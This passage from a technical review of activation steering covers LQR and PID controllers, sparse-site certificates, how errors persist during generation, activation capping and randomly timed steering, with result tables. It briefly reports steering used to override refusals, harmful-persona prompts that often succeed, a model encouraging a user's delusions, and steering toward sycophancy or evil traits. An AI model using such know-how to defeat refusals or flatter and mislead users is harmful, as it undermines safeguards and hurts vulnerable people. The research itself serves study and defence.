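| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.22 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 1.12 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Toxicity fell by a factor of 110 for the smallest model and a factor of 5 for the largest. Perplexity rose for all eight models and more than doubled for Qwen-2.5-3B. Scores on a general knowledge test changed little. The steering also worked without any new fitting on a second set of toxic prompts, where it reduced the toxicity of Llama-3-8B from 7.18% to 0.24%.

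Some of LQR's advantage over other methods may come from steering harder. On Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT, which doesn't plan across layers, reduced toxicity to 0.50% and left perplexity slightly below its unsteered level. LQR reduced toxicity to 0.18% but raised perplexity by more than a third. A fair comparison would match the methods on either toxicity or perplexity.

Comparing LQR with a PID controller, which followed the same targets without a model of the layers, shows the value of planning more clearly. On Llama-3.2-1B, both methods reduced toxicity to 0.04%, but perplexity rose to 192 with PID and only to 11.9 with LQR. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the two methods had almost identical toxicity and perplexity. Planning across layers may matter more for small models, which Skifstad and colleagues describe as more sensitive to oversteering.

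### A certificate for a few sites

LQR acts at every layer, whereas Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, looks for the smallest set of sites that can produce a requested change. Each candidate consists of a site and a direction. The site might be the output of one attention head (a small unit that draws information from earlier tokens) at one position in the text.

An intervention earns a certificate if it meets three conditions:

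- **Target error:** the length of (requested change − achieved change), divided by the length of the requested change, is at most ε.
- **Off-target change:** the average KL divergence on a separate set of prompts, with the base model's distribution first, is at most δ.
- **Energy:** the squared lengths of the added vectors, summed over sites and averaged over prompts, come to at most κ.

The reference limits are 0.4 for the target error, 0.001 nats for the off-target change and 2 for the energy. Suppose a developer wants to raise a score by 3 on one prompt and by 4 on another, and the intervention raises it by 3 and 2 respectively. The error is (0, 2), so the target error is 2/5 = 0.4, which just meets the limit. Doing nothing gives a target error of 1.

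One task uses prompts such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", which GPT-2 small, an early language model, should complete with "Anna". Each prompt is paired with an altered version, and the intervention has to give the model the same preference between the two names on the altered prompt as on the original.

In another task, Zhang gave Qwen3-4B exam questions with four options. The altered version of each question swaps the correct option with a wrong one. The intervention must restore the model's original preference among the letters, so it succeeds when the model chooses a letter that is now wrong. The task therefore measures how well the intervention controls the answer, not whether it improves it.

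### Two ways to pick the sites

The name task has 576 candidates, which form nearly 300 quadrillion sets of eight. Finding the fewest control sites is hard in the worst case even for linear systems, so Zhang uses methods that add one candidate at a time, starting from a linear estimate of how much each candidate would change the score on each prompt. Zhang then fits all the strengths together and tests the result in the real model. The bound on the linear estimate's error is proportional to the energy, so doubling every strength quadruples the bound.

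Driver-OMP repeatedly adds the candidate whose pattern of effects best matches the change still missing, and refits the strengths each time. Coverage-Driver scores each candidate by how much of the requested change it achieves on each prompt. The score for a prompt stops growing once the chosen candidates achieve the full change requested for it, so later choices favour prompts where part of the change is still missing.

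The two methods can pick different candidates. Suppose three prompts each need a change of 2. Candidate A changes each of them by 0.2, while candidate B changes the first two by 2 and doesn't affect the third. A basic version of Driver-OMP picks A, because its effects are exactly proportional to the needed changes and a strength of 10 would make them large enough. Coverage-Driver picks B, which produces the full change on two prompts, and then looks for a candidate that affects the third.

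The full version of Driver-OMP also accounts for the size of the push, which could lead it to pick B as well. Zhang left that term out of the repeated tests on multiple-choice questions, but still penalised large strengths when fitting them. A candidate like A would then get too little strength to have the needed effect. This may be one reason Driver-OMP had larger errors than Coverage-Driver on new questions.

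Coverage-Driver adds the best remaining candidate each time, which guarantees at least 63% of the highest coverage possible with the same number of sites. This guarantee doesn't apply to the model's actual behaviour, because coverage is calculated from the linear estimate.

Other methods learn which sites to change during training. LinEAS learns corrections for many layers together, and an optional penalty can set some corrections to exactly zero. CAS-BiPO changes between 10% and 30% of activations, which is much less sparse than eight candidates out of 576 (1.4%). Control Reinforcement Learning uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. A program trained by reinforcement learning picks a feature to steer at each token.

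### How well eight sites fit

Zhang first measured the target error on the same prompts used to choose the sites and fit the strengths. Each method could use up to eight sites. "Humanities" and "STEM" are two groups of exam questions.

| Method | Names | Humanities | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Largest individual effects | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
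| Random sites | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Search in the real model | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Both of Zhang's methods did much better than random sites, with average errors between 0.06 and 0.29. The search in the last row did best, but it has to run the model on up to 32 candidates before adding each site.

These results came from very favourable conditions. The direction for each prompt was the difference between the model's activations on that prompt and on its partner, so the intervention contained information about the desired answer. In ordinary use, a developer who could run the model on the partner prompt could read that answer from the output.

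The multiple-choice tests in the table were especially easy in this respect because their candidate sites included the residual stream after every layer. At the last layer, adding the full difference at the answer position would copy the partner's final activation and exactly reproduce the partner's scores, so a single site could reach zero error.

Sites can also interfere with each other. On the name task, Zhang started with one attention head and added six more sites one at a time. The average error, relative to the original score, rose from 0.59 to 0.70 after the first addition. With all seven sites it was 0.35, and 29 of the 64 prompts were still off by more than 30%. A site that looks useful by itself may therefore increase the error when combined with others, so it helps to refit the strengths and check the result in the real model.

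### Six tests of control

Reaching a target once, on familiar prompts, is weak evidence of control, so Zhang proposes six tests. Most of them use new prompts to compare a direction derived from each prompt's own partner with a fixed direction, which is the average difference over the prompts used for fitting. The table shows the results for Coverage-Driver on STEM questions. The first four tests intervened on attention heads. The reuse test was a separate experiment on larger components, such as a layer's whole output.

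| Test | Question | Prompt's own direction | Fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Is the target error at most 0.4? | 8 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 runs |
| Signed reversal | Does the opposite push undo the change? | 8 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 runs |
| Dose response | Does the effect grow steadily with strength? | 6 of 8 runs | 4 of 8 runs |
| Feedback | Does adjusting the strength bring the average score to a chosen value? | 47 of 48 targets | 7 of 48 targets |
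| Off-target preservation | Is the KL divergence on other prompts at most 0.001? | 0 of 8 runs | not measured |
| Reuse on new questions | How much of the requested change remains? | 94% after refitting the strengths | 4% with everything fixed |

The source of the direction mattered far more than the method for choosing sites. With each prompt's own direction, Coverage-Driver had an average target error of 0.17 on new STEM questions, and choosing the sites with the largest individual effects did equally well. With fixed directions, every method had an error slightly above 1, no better than leaving the model alone.

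Averaging probably explains much of this failure. The intervention may have to move the answer from B to D in one question and from C to A in another. These changes have little in common, so their average doesn't point reliably towards the right letter. The dose tests support this explanation, since a stronger push along fixed directions moved the scores steadily towards the target in four runs on STEM questions and steadily away from it in the other four.

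Adjusting the strength through feedback did not make up for a poor direction. The controller in this test measured the average score over a batch of questions, compared it with the target and changed the overall strength in proportion to the difference. With each prompt's own direction, it needed about four measurements per target. With fixed directions, it reached 7 of 48 targets, and 3 of the 48 were within tolerance before it made any adjustment.

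### Which parts of an intervention carry over

The reuse test evaluates the choice of sites separately from the strengths and directions. When Zhang kept the sites that Driver-OMP had chosen but used the new questions' own directions and refitted the strengths on those questions, the intervention recovered about 99% of the requested change. When Zhang also kept the original strengths and directions, it recovered about 2%.

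Random sites recovered about 75% after the same refitting, so the high figure isn't strong evidence that the chosen sites are special. With everything fixed, random sites recovered 2% to 4%. Many sites in this experiment carry much of the answer, so almost any of them will work if the controller already has the right directions and strengths.

Results were more encouraging for sentiment, where the task was to make GPT-2 small favour words such as "great" over words such as "awful". This task requires the same kind of change in every prompt. With fixed directions and strengths, Coverage-Driver recovered 81% of the average change on new prompts using three sites, 89% using five and 94% using eight, compared with 11% for eight random sites.

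Even so, the target error with eight sites was 0.75, well above the limit of 0.4. Errors on individual prompts can cancel out in an average. If two prompts each need a change of 2 and the intervention changes one by 4 and the other by 0, the average is right, but the target error is 1. The 94% also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 54 percentage points. A fixed intervention like this might be enough to make a large collection of texts more positive on average, but a developer couldn't rely on it for any particular text.

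### Side effects and the price of few sites

The off-target test measured how much the interventions changed the next-token distribution on 32 exam questions outside the fitting data. For the multiple-choice interventions, the average KL divergence was between 0.11 and 0.58 nats, at least a hundred times the limit of 0.001. A few extreme cases raised the averages for Driver-OMP, where the largest value was 17.7 nats. But the median was between 0.05 and 0.06 nats for every method, so the typical question was affected too.

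These figures overstate how much the interventions disturb unrelated behaviour. The off-target prompts were also multiple-choice questions, and the intervention used each question's own direction, which points towards a different set of answer scores. An intervention designed to change answers to such questions is likely to change these too. The figures also don't apply to the fully fixed interventions that recovered 2% of the change, because Zhang didn't run those on the off-target questions.

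The sentiment interventions are a better test, because exam questions have little to do with positive or negative wording and the directions were fixed. Their average KL divergence was between 0.006 and 0.012 nats, far lower than for the multiple-choice interventions but still above the limit in every run. Driver-OMP caused about half as much off-target change as Coverage-Driver, but it recovered only 53% of the average sentiment change, compared with 94% for Coverage-Driver, so its smaller off-target change may simply reflect weaker steering.

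At the reference limits, all of these multiple-choice and sentiment interventions failed the off-target condition, so none could have earned the certificate. The full method can penalise off-target change and limit the energy while fitting the strengths, but the multiple-choice experiments did neither. Adding both constraints would probably reduce the side effects, though it might take more than eight sites to reach the same target error. The experiments measured only the model's scores for the next token, so they don't show whether an intervention at a few sites would keep its effect over a longer reply.

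## Whether a correction lasts

When a controller stops steering, the model continues generating from the corrected text. How soon the controller must act again depends on whether the model tends to undo errors, keep them or make them worse.

### Three ways an error can develop

Let e be the distance from the intended behaviour, with 0 meaning on target. At each step the old error is multiplied by a number a, and chance adds or subtracts 1:

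e(t+1) = a · e(t) ± 1

A controller resets the error to zero whenever it reaches 5 in either direction.

| a | An error of 5, ten steps later, without new noise | Average time between resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 | about 100 steps |
| 1 | 5 | 25 steps |
| 1.1 | 13 | about 15 steps |

With a = 0.9, the error stays small even without a controller. Each step multiplies the variance by 0.81 and adds 1, so the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The standard deviation is then 2.3, and the error is more than 5 from zero only about 3% of the time. With a = 1, the error is the random walk from the earlier comparison of clocks and thresholds, and its variance grows without limit. With a = 1.1, uncorrected errors compound, and the standard deviation passes 5 after about 10 steps and 100 after about 40. The random walk's standard deviation after 40 steps is only 6.3.

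The effect of a correction is multiplied by a at each step, just as an error is. Removing one unit of error now lowers the error ten steps later by 0.35 units if a = 0.9, by 1 if a = 1 and by 2.6 if a = 1.1. When a is below 1, the correction fades, but the error would have faded without it.

A stable system can also settle away from its target. If something pushes the error up by 1 at every step and a = 0.9, the error settles around 10. After a reset to zero, it climbs back to 6.5 within ten steps. To keep such a system on target, the controller has to remove the push or keep acting against it.

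### Fluency recovers

Researchers long worried that language models would be unstable in this sense, because they are trained on text written by people but generate from their own text, where small oddities might accumulate. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this on a model trained on Wikipedia. They gave it openings from either real articles or its own writing, and scored the next 20 words. Real openings improved the scores by only about 1%, and the gap didn't widen as the openings grew from 20 to 60 words.

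The model also recovered from much worse text. Shuffling the words of real openings lowered the quality of the model's continuation by roughly 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing.

For fluency, then, a seems to be below 1. The scores measured how much the text resembled Wikipedia, so they wouldn't reveal a false statement that later sentences build on. He et al. acknowledge that a model that ignored its context entirely would easily pass their test.

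### Wrong values stay, and errors invite more errors

By contrast, a change to a number that the model copies forward can last. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time and number each record, without reasoning first. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the counter by 10 in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number, and its count was still off by 10 when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later.

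This is almost exactly the case a = 1. When each new message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Serval repeated the reminder every time, so the test doesn't show whether one reminder would have been enough. But the false value persisted, which suggests that a true one might too.

Errors can also make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The researchers then gave the models artificial histories with different shares of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models weren't less susceptible,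 but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this kind of compounding by multiplying the failure probability by 1 + c at each step. If the first step fails 1% of the time and c is 0.1, the twentieth fails 6% of the time. This model is a rough approximation, and the paper doesn't estimate c from data.

Long texts can fail even if one error doesn't make others more likely. If every step succeeds 99% of the time and the model can't undo a mistake, the chance of a flawless run falls below half after 69 steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every step is equally risky, arguing that most of the risk lies in a small number of key tokens. A 1,000-token text is almost never error-free if every token has a 1% risk of error, but 61% of such texts would be error-free if only 50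 of the tokens carried that risk. A controller would then need to check only those 50 tokens.

Repetition fits the one-line model less well, because a looping model has settled into a stable but wrong pattern instead of moving further and further away. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes such loops as self-reinforcing and hard to escape. After a small push, the model may fall back into the loop, so a controller might have to delete the repeated text or act before the loop forms. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports one possible warning sign, a sudden shift of attention towards high-entropy tokens just before the repetition starts. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping had become less severe in models trained to follow instructions but returned with reasoning models, whose training texts contain a lot of backtracking and rechecking.

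### Reasoning models and agents often correct themselves

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so they have a chance to notice mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the reasoning of nine such models at five points, for example by adding a wrong step, a made-up fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer. They often reacted with a phrase such as "Wait", and the share of sentences expressing doubt returned to normal within about five sentences.

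The models needed extra text to recover. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer, and a Wikipedia paragraph made it at least 53% longer. The ninth model's reasoning grew to several times its original length after every kind of disturbance.

Paraphrasing was meant to be a harmless disturbance, but it did the most consistent damage. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far without changing its content, the expressions of doubt mostly disappeared, and the reasoning model continued in the same confident style. For most models the reasoning became much shorter, and accuracy fell. A controller that tidies up a model's hesitant wording could therefore remove the habit that lets the model correct itself.

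These tests were favourable to the models, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and many of the inserted errors were conspicuous. A model's own mistakes tend to be more plausible to it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to fix artificial errors and found that the skill carried over poorly to errors the models made themselves. Even when a model detected its mistake, it often made the same one again.

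Recovery also gets harder the longer a model continues from a mistake. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) found that accuracy fell as a misleading opening grew longer. Training models to continue from failed openings slowed the decline, though these models gained slightly less from correct openings.

In one test, von Recum and colleagues disturbed a model's reasoning 30% of the way through and had a different model finish it. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 65.3% of the problems when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1% when it continued that of the much stronger QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B continued the small model's reasoning, it solved 97.1%. The stronger model's opening therefore hardly helped once the small model took over, and having the stronger model write the rest closed nearly all of the gap between them.

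AI agents, which carry out tasks by clicking, typing and using other software, recover from about half their mistakes without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs and found that the agents fixed 725 of them. The recovery rate was 55% in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%.

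When agents did recover, they typically needed two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web, though the slowest recovery took 78. A controller that waited two steps before correcting a desktop agent would therefore avoid at least a quarter of its corrections. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how much harm the error can cause in the meantime. Waiting does little harm if the agent has only clicked the wrong tab, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

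Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to tell, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents never fixed, depending on the model. Nobody intervened in these runs, so they don't show whether help at those moments would have worked. Agents that fixed all their errors completed 60% of their tasks, while those that fixed only some completed 18%, about the same as those that fixed none.

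A controller would work better with a separate tolerance and waiting time for each kind of error, because no single value of *a* describes a language model.

### Long conversations

Conversations give a model more time to drift. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that the drift levels off instead of growing without limit. At each turn they measured the KL divergence D between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. They then fitted a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

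change in D = c + b · D

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, so it settles around −c/b. In the one-line model, a = 1 + b.

In an eight-turn writing task with increasingly awkward instructions, *b* was −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, which makes *a* almost zero. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back. But *b* would also be about −1 if each turn's divergence were independent of the one before, because an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The results are therefore good evidence that drift didn't build up over eight turns, but weak evidence that the models were correcting themselves.

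They also tested reminders of the goal. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge's average rating rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In some cases the divergence later rose again. In the writing task, reminders lowered the estimated settling level for two models but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fit with reminders gave a = −1.44, which would mean that deviations change sign and grow at every turn. More likely, eight turns are too few to estimate the line reliably.

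*The Assistant Axis* later studied conversations of up to 15 turns. When the models helped with code or writing, their activations stayed close to the usual assistant persona, but they moved away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to the persona, but much less of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position.

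So the model may be responding mainly to continued pressure from the user, with little momentum of its own. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen3-32B play a dealer in illegal information, but the persona faded after the user asked several ordinary how-to questions. The model then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. If the latest message matters most, a correction in one turn will probably wear off when the next difficult message arrives. However, each message also depends on the conversation before it, so the effect of the latest message is hard to separate from the effect of earlier ones.

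### Removing a lasting offset

Correcting in proportion to the current error can't fully cancel a constant push. Take the stable system with a = 0.9 and a push of 1, and let the controller subtract u before each step:

e(k+1) = 0.9 · (e(k) − u(k)) + 1

If the controller always removes half the error, the error settles at 1.8. It can't reach zero, because the correction would then be zero too while the push continued. Stronger corrections reduce the remaining error, but only to about 0.5 before they overshoot so badly that the error never settles.

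Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, point out that common steering methods have this weakness. A steering vector based on the difference between average activations is a correction proportional to the error. Their method, PID steering, uses the three terms of a standard industrial controller:

u(k) = Kp · e(k) + Ki · (sum of earlier errors) + Kd · (e(k) − e(k−1))

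The proportional term, with strength Kp, responds to the current error. The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps growing as long as an offset remains. In the example, it stops changing only when the error is zero and the accumulated correction cancels the push.

The integral term also causes overshoot, because the sum of past errors is still large when the error reaches zero. With Kp = 0.5, Ki = 0.2 and a starting error of 10, the error falls past zero to −3.1 after five steps before it returns. The derivative term reduces the correction when the error is falling quickly, which limits the overshoot. It needs careful tuning, since Kd = 0.3 only reduces the overshoot from 3.1 to 2.9 in this example.

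In PID steering, k is the layer number, not the token position. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the errors in advance from two sets of example prompts. They correct one layer, measure the average error that reaches the next, and so on. The resulting steering vectors stay the same during generation, so the feedback compensates for how later layers change earlier corrections, but it can't respond to a reply that starts to drift at token 200. LQR steering does adjust its correction to the current activation.

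The table compares PID steering with Mean-AcT, the method it extends. Both calculate their vectors layer by layer. Toxicity is the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic, and knowledge is the score on a general knowledge test.

| Model | Method | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 0.68 | 14.92 | 51.8 |
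| Gemma-2-2B | PID | 0.51 | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 1.21 | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | PID | 0.72 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Steering without PID already achieves most of the reduction. On Gemma, PID's additional gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and it comes with slightly worse perplexity and knowledge. On Llama, the gain is larger, and perplexity and knowledge are no worse than with Mean-AcT. In a separate test of how well steering could override refusals, PID beat the plain difference vector by about 2 points on four models and 6 on a fifth.

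### Acting only outside the normal range

A controller that works during generation can wait until an activation leaves its normal range. *The Assistant Axis* calls its version activation capping:

h becomes h − v · min( h·v − τ, 0 )

Here v is the direction of the assistant persona, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted reading. If τ is 5, a reading of 7 stays as it is and a reading of 3 is raised to 5. This is the smallest change that reaches the boundary, as in Cheng and colleagues' toxicity controller. *The Assistant Axis* applies it at every token, in 8 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80.

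Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Many of these prompts still worked, because without capping they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the models studied. The result is also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and picked the one that did best on these measures.

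The evidence that capping prevents gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, the unsteered Qwen model encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, and in another it supported a user's withdrawal from other people. With capping, it answered the first user more cautiously and encouraged the second to talk to others. The users' messages were the same in both versions, so the replays don't show how a person would have responded to the better answers. Capping also stayed on throughout, so the replays don't show whether the model would remain stable once capping was switched off.

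Capping may act more often than its description suggests, because the best threshold was close to the average reading of the model's ordinary assistant replies. If those readings are spread evenly around their average, capping changes about half of them, though usually only a little.

The normal range also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary replies in some language lie below the English threshold, capping will push them up even when nothing is wrong.

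### When the controller causes the trouble

A controller can turn a harmless error into an unstable one by reacting too strongly to old information. Suppose errors persist (a = 1), and at each step the controller removes a share g of the error it measured d steps earlier. By a standard result, the error dies out only if

g < 2 · sin( π / (4d + 2) )

The upper limit on g is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.28 with five steps, and 0.15 with ten. Beyond the limit, the controller keeps correcting errors that it has already removed, and the swings grow. A monitor that averages its score over the last 20 tokens is, in effect, about ten tokens late, so a controller that relies on it has to make small corrections or wait for each one to affect the score before making another.

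Gates that turn a fixed amount of steering on and off can also switch too rapidly. Suppose a gate opens when a risk score is above 0.5, and the score hovers around 0.5 with independent noise at each token. The gate then changes state every two tokens on average, and the text alternates between steered and unsteered passages. Engineers reduce this switching with hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for switching on and off. If the gate opens at 0.6 and closes at 0.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, it changes state only about once every 44 tokens. However, it also opens later and keeps steering for a while after the risk has fallen. Capping avoids abrupt switching because its push starts from zero at the threshold and grows gradually.

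A correction can also cause new errors that then need correcting. In Serval's ledger task, the model had to keep a count and recognise codes it had seen before. Listing those codes before each record roughly halved the rate of recognition errors, but the model then lost count in all 20 runs, which it never did without the list. Repeating the task's rules before each record was worse, and led to a recognition error within 25 steps in all eight runs. A controller that responded to each new error with more text could have made things worse each time. The type of text mattered, though. With irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, but adding a short reminder of the exact count kept it right in all 20.

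If each correction triggers another with probability p, a single correction leads on average to 1/(1 − p) corrections in total. That is 2 if p is 0.5 and 10 if p is 0.9. A cooldown, like the eight-token one that Trivedi and colleagues use, can stop one correction from triggering the next.

The safe length of the cooldown depends on a. Over eight steps without correction, an error shrinks to 43% of its size if a = 0.9 but more than doubles if a = 1.1. Waiting is therefore safe for errors that the model tends to undo by itself. For errors that compound, the controller needs a short cooldown, or an exception that lets it act immediately when the error is large.

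## Fewer strong corrections or many weak ones

A controller that acts less often can compensate by making each correction stronger. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the damage from a correction grows with its strength.

### How damage grows with strength

Suppose a controller steers a share r of the tokens with strength s. The intended effect is proportional to the total push, and each steered token suffers damage of k·s², such as a loss of fluency. The average damage per generated token is then

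k · r · s²

Halving r and doubling s leaves the total push unchanged but doubles the damage, because half as many tokens are steered and the damage to each is four times as large. With k = 1, steering all 100 tokens of a reply at strength 1 does 100 units of damage, while steering 50 of them at strength 2 does 200. The energy used by the single integrator followed the same rule.

A fixed penalty c for each steered token can reverse the ranking. With c = 4, the total penalty for the same total push is 500 units when spread over all 100 tokens, 400 over 50 tokens and 500 over 25. The best strength in this model is √(c/k), which is 2 here, regardless of how large an effect the developer wants. The best way to get a larger effect is therefore to steer more tokens at that strength, and to push harder only once the controller is steering all of them.

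### A coin flip at every token

In the coin-flip experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues took their steering vector from the ten sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed most between texts with and without a behaviour. At each token, they added the vector at one layer with probability p. The models had to continue highly toxic prompts without toxicity, or continue neutral Reddit comments in a fearful or sad tone, and classifiers scored the results. They tuned the steering strength while steering every token, then used that strength for all values of p.

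On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, a steering rate of 0.7 kept more than three quarters of the effect. Perplexity and repetition rose with more steering, so lower rates also gave more fluent text.

Gemma-2-2B needed more steering to produce fear. The table shows the change in the average probability the classifiers assigned to toxicity and fear. In the last two rows, the controller steered only the opening of the text, in about nine out of ten replies.

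| Which tokens | Share of tokens steered | Drop in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random | 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| Random | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Steering 49% of the tokens achieved 90% of the toxicity reduction seen at the highest steering rate, but only 43% of the increase in fear. Fear keeps increasing with the number of steered tokens after toxicity has leveled off.

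Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that steering random positions works better than concentrating the steering at the start, but their main comparison gives both methods the same p, so steering the start affects far fewer tokens. When both methods steered similar shares of tokens, steering the first 32 did slightly better than steering random ones on both tasks, by margins within the reported uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that neither method is consistently better when the shares match.

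For toxicity, the opening may even matter more than the rest. About a tenth of the replies in the "First 32" row received no steering, so the average drop in the others was about 0.256, roughly what random steering achieved with 71% of the tokens. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the first words of a reply largely determine whether the model refuses.

The method combined sparsity with other safeguards for fluency. After each intervention, it restored the activation's original length and limited its component along the steering direction. It also penalised repeated words. In a test on Gemma, these added safeguards together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds.

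### Stronger pushes at lower rates

At each rate, Eshraghi and colleagues also looked for the strength that produced the most fear without harming fluency. As the rate fell from 100% to 20%, the best strength rose from 2.5 to 5 for Llama and from 30 to 35 for Gemma. The total push (strength multiplied by rate) still fell, by 60% for Llama and 77% for Gemma.

They interpret this as evidence that the outcome depends on the cumulative dose, and that sparse steering achieves a comparable effect with a smaller dose. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if only the dose mattered, a smaller dose would have a smaller effect. They also plot the best strengths but not the gains at those strengths. At Gemma's original strength, steering 29% of the tokens produced less than a quarter of the fear gain from steering 87%. Increasing the strength by 17% is unlikely to close that gap.

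The quadratic model gives a simpler account of Llama's result. If text stays fluent as long as total damage stays within a fixed limit, the strength can rise in proportion to 1/√r as the rate r falls. At a rate of 20%, each push could be 2.2 times as strong as in dense steering, close to the doubling for Llama, but the overall effect would be less than half as large. Gemma's strength hardly rose, which suggests that even a single strong push harmed its text. This is only a rough check because it covers two models and one emotion.

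Other models also have a narrow range of useful strengths. When Fan and colleagues used dense steering, the success rate rose and then fell as the steering became stronger. Across all the strengths they tried, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. Surface features such as emojis were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7% to 15%. For some behaviours, a small increase in strength took the steering from too weak to strong enough to make replies incoherent. A controller can't intervene half as often by doubling the strength of each correction if the stronger corrections make the text incoherent.

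### Why random timing can be enough

Random timing worked for tone, but Hu and colleagues found that a random gate did poorly in value-guided decoding. This may be because pushes towards a style add up over many tokens, while a choice between two continuations has to be made at the right token.

Suppose a 100-token text reads as fearful once any 30 of its tokens are steered. Steering each token with probability 0.5 will almost always be enough. Now suppose the outcome depends on a single choice between a sound approach and a flawed one. Random steering at the same rate misses that choice in half the replies, while a gate that detects it needs to act only once.

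This is an interpretation, and the two methods differ in other ways. A change to an activation persists in the cache, whereas reweighted probabilities affect later tokens only through the token the model picks. Random steering may therefore work because each change persists, rather than because the task is about style.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would compare random and informed gates that intervene equally often. It would test them on a style task and on a task with one decisive choice, using both activation steering and guided decoding. If the difference comes from the task, random timing should do well on style and badly on the decisive choice with either method. The second experiment would rebuild the cache from the text alone after every steered token, so that steering could affect later tokens only through the chosen words. If randomly timed activation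 steering then stopped working, the cache would be the better explanation.

Better timing can help even with style. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt asking for a personality trait changes a model's activations. The prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They then trained a steering method to imitate this, with a separate strength for each token:

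strength = max( 0, w·h + b )

Here h is the current activation, and w and b are learned. Where w·h + b is negative, the method doesn't push at all.

They compared this with a constant push trained in the same way, and adjusted both so that the text was as coherent as with prompting. The traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. When they steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the constant push scored 50 out of 100 for expressing the trait and the token-specific push scored 75. On the other two models, the token-specific push scored 9 and 12 points higher than the constant one. When they steered all the layers, the gap was much smaller, and on one model the constant push did better.

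Later layers may partly make up for a badly timed push. When Heyman and Vandeputte applied a constant push at one layer, the steered activations there were less similar to those produced by the prompt than unsteered activations were, but a few layers later they were more similar. If the network redistributes a constant push in this way, it may do the same for a random one.

### Side effects on other behaviours

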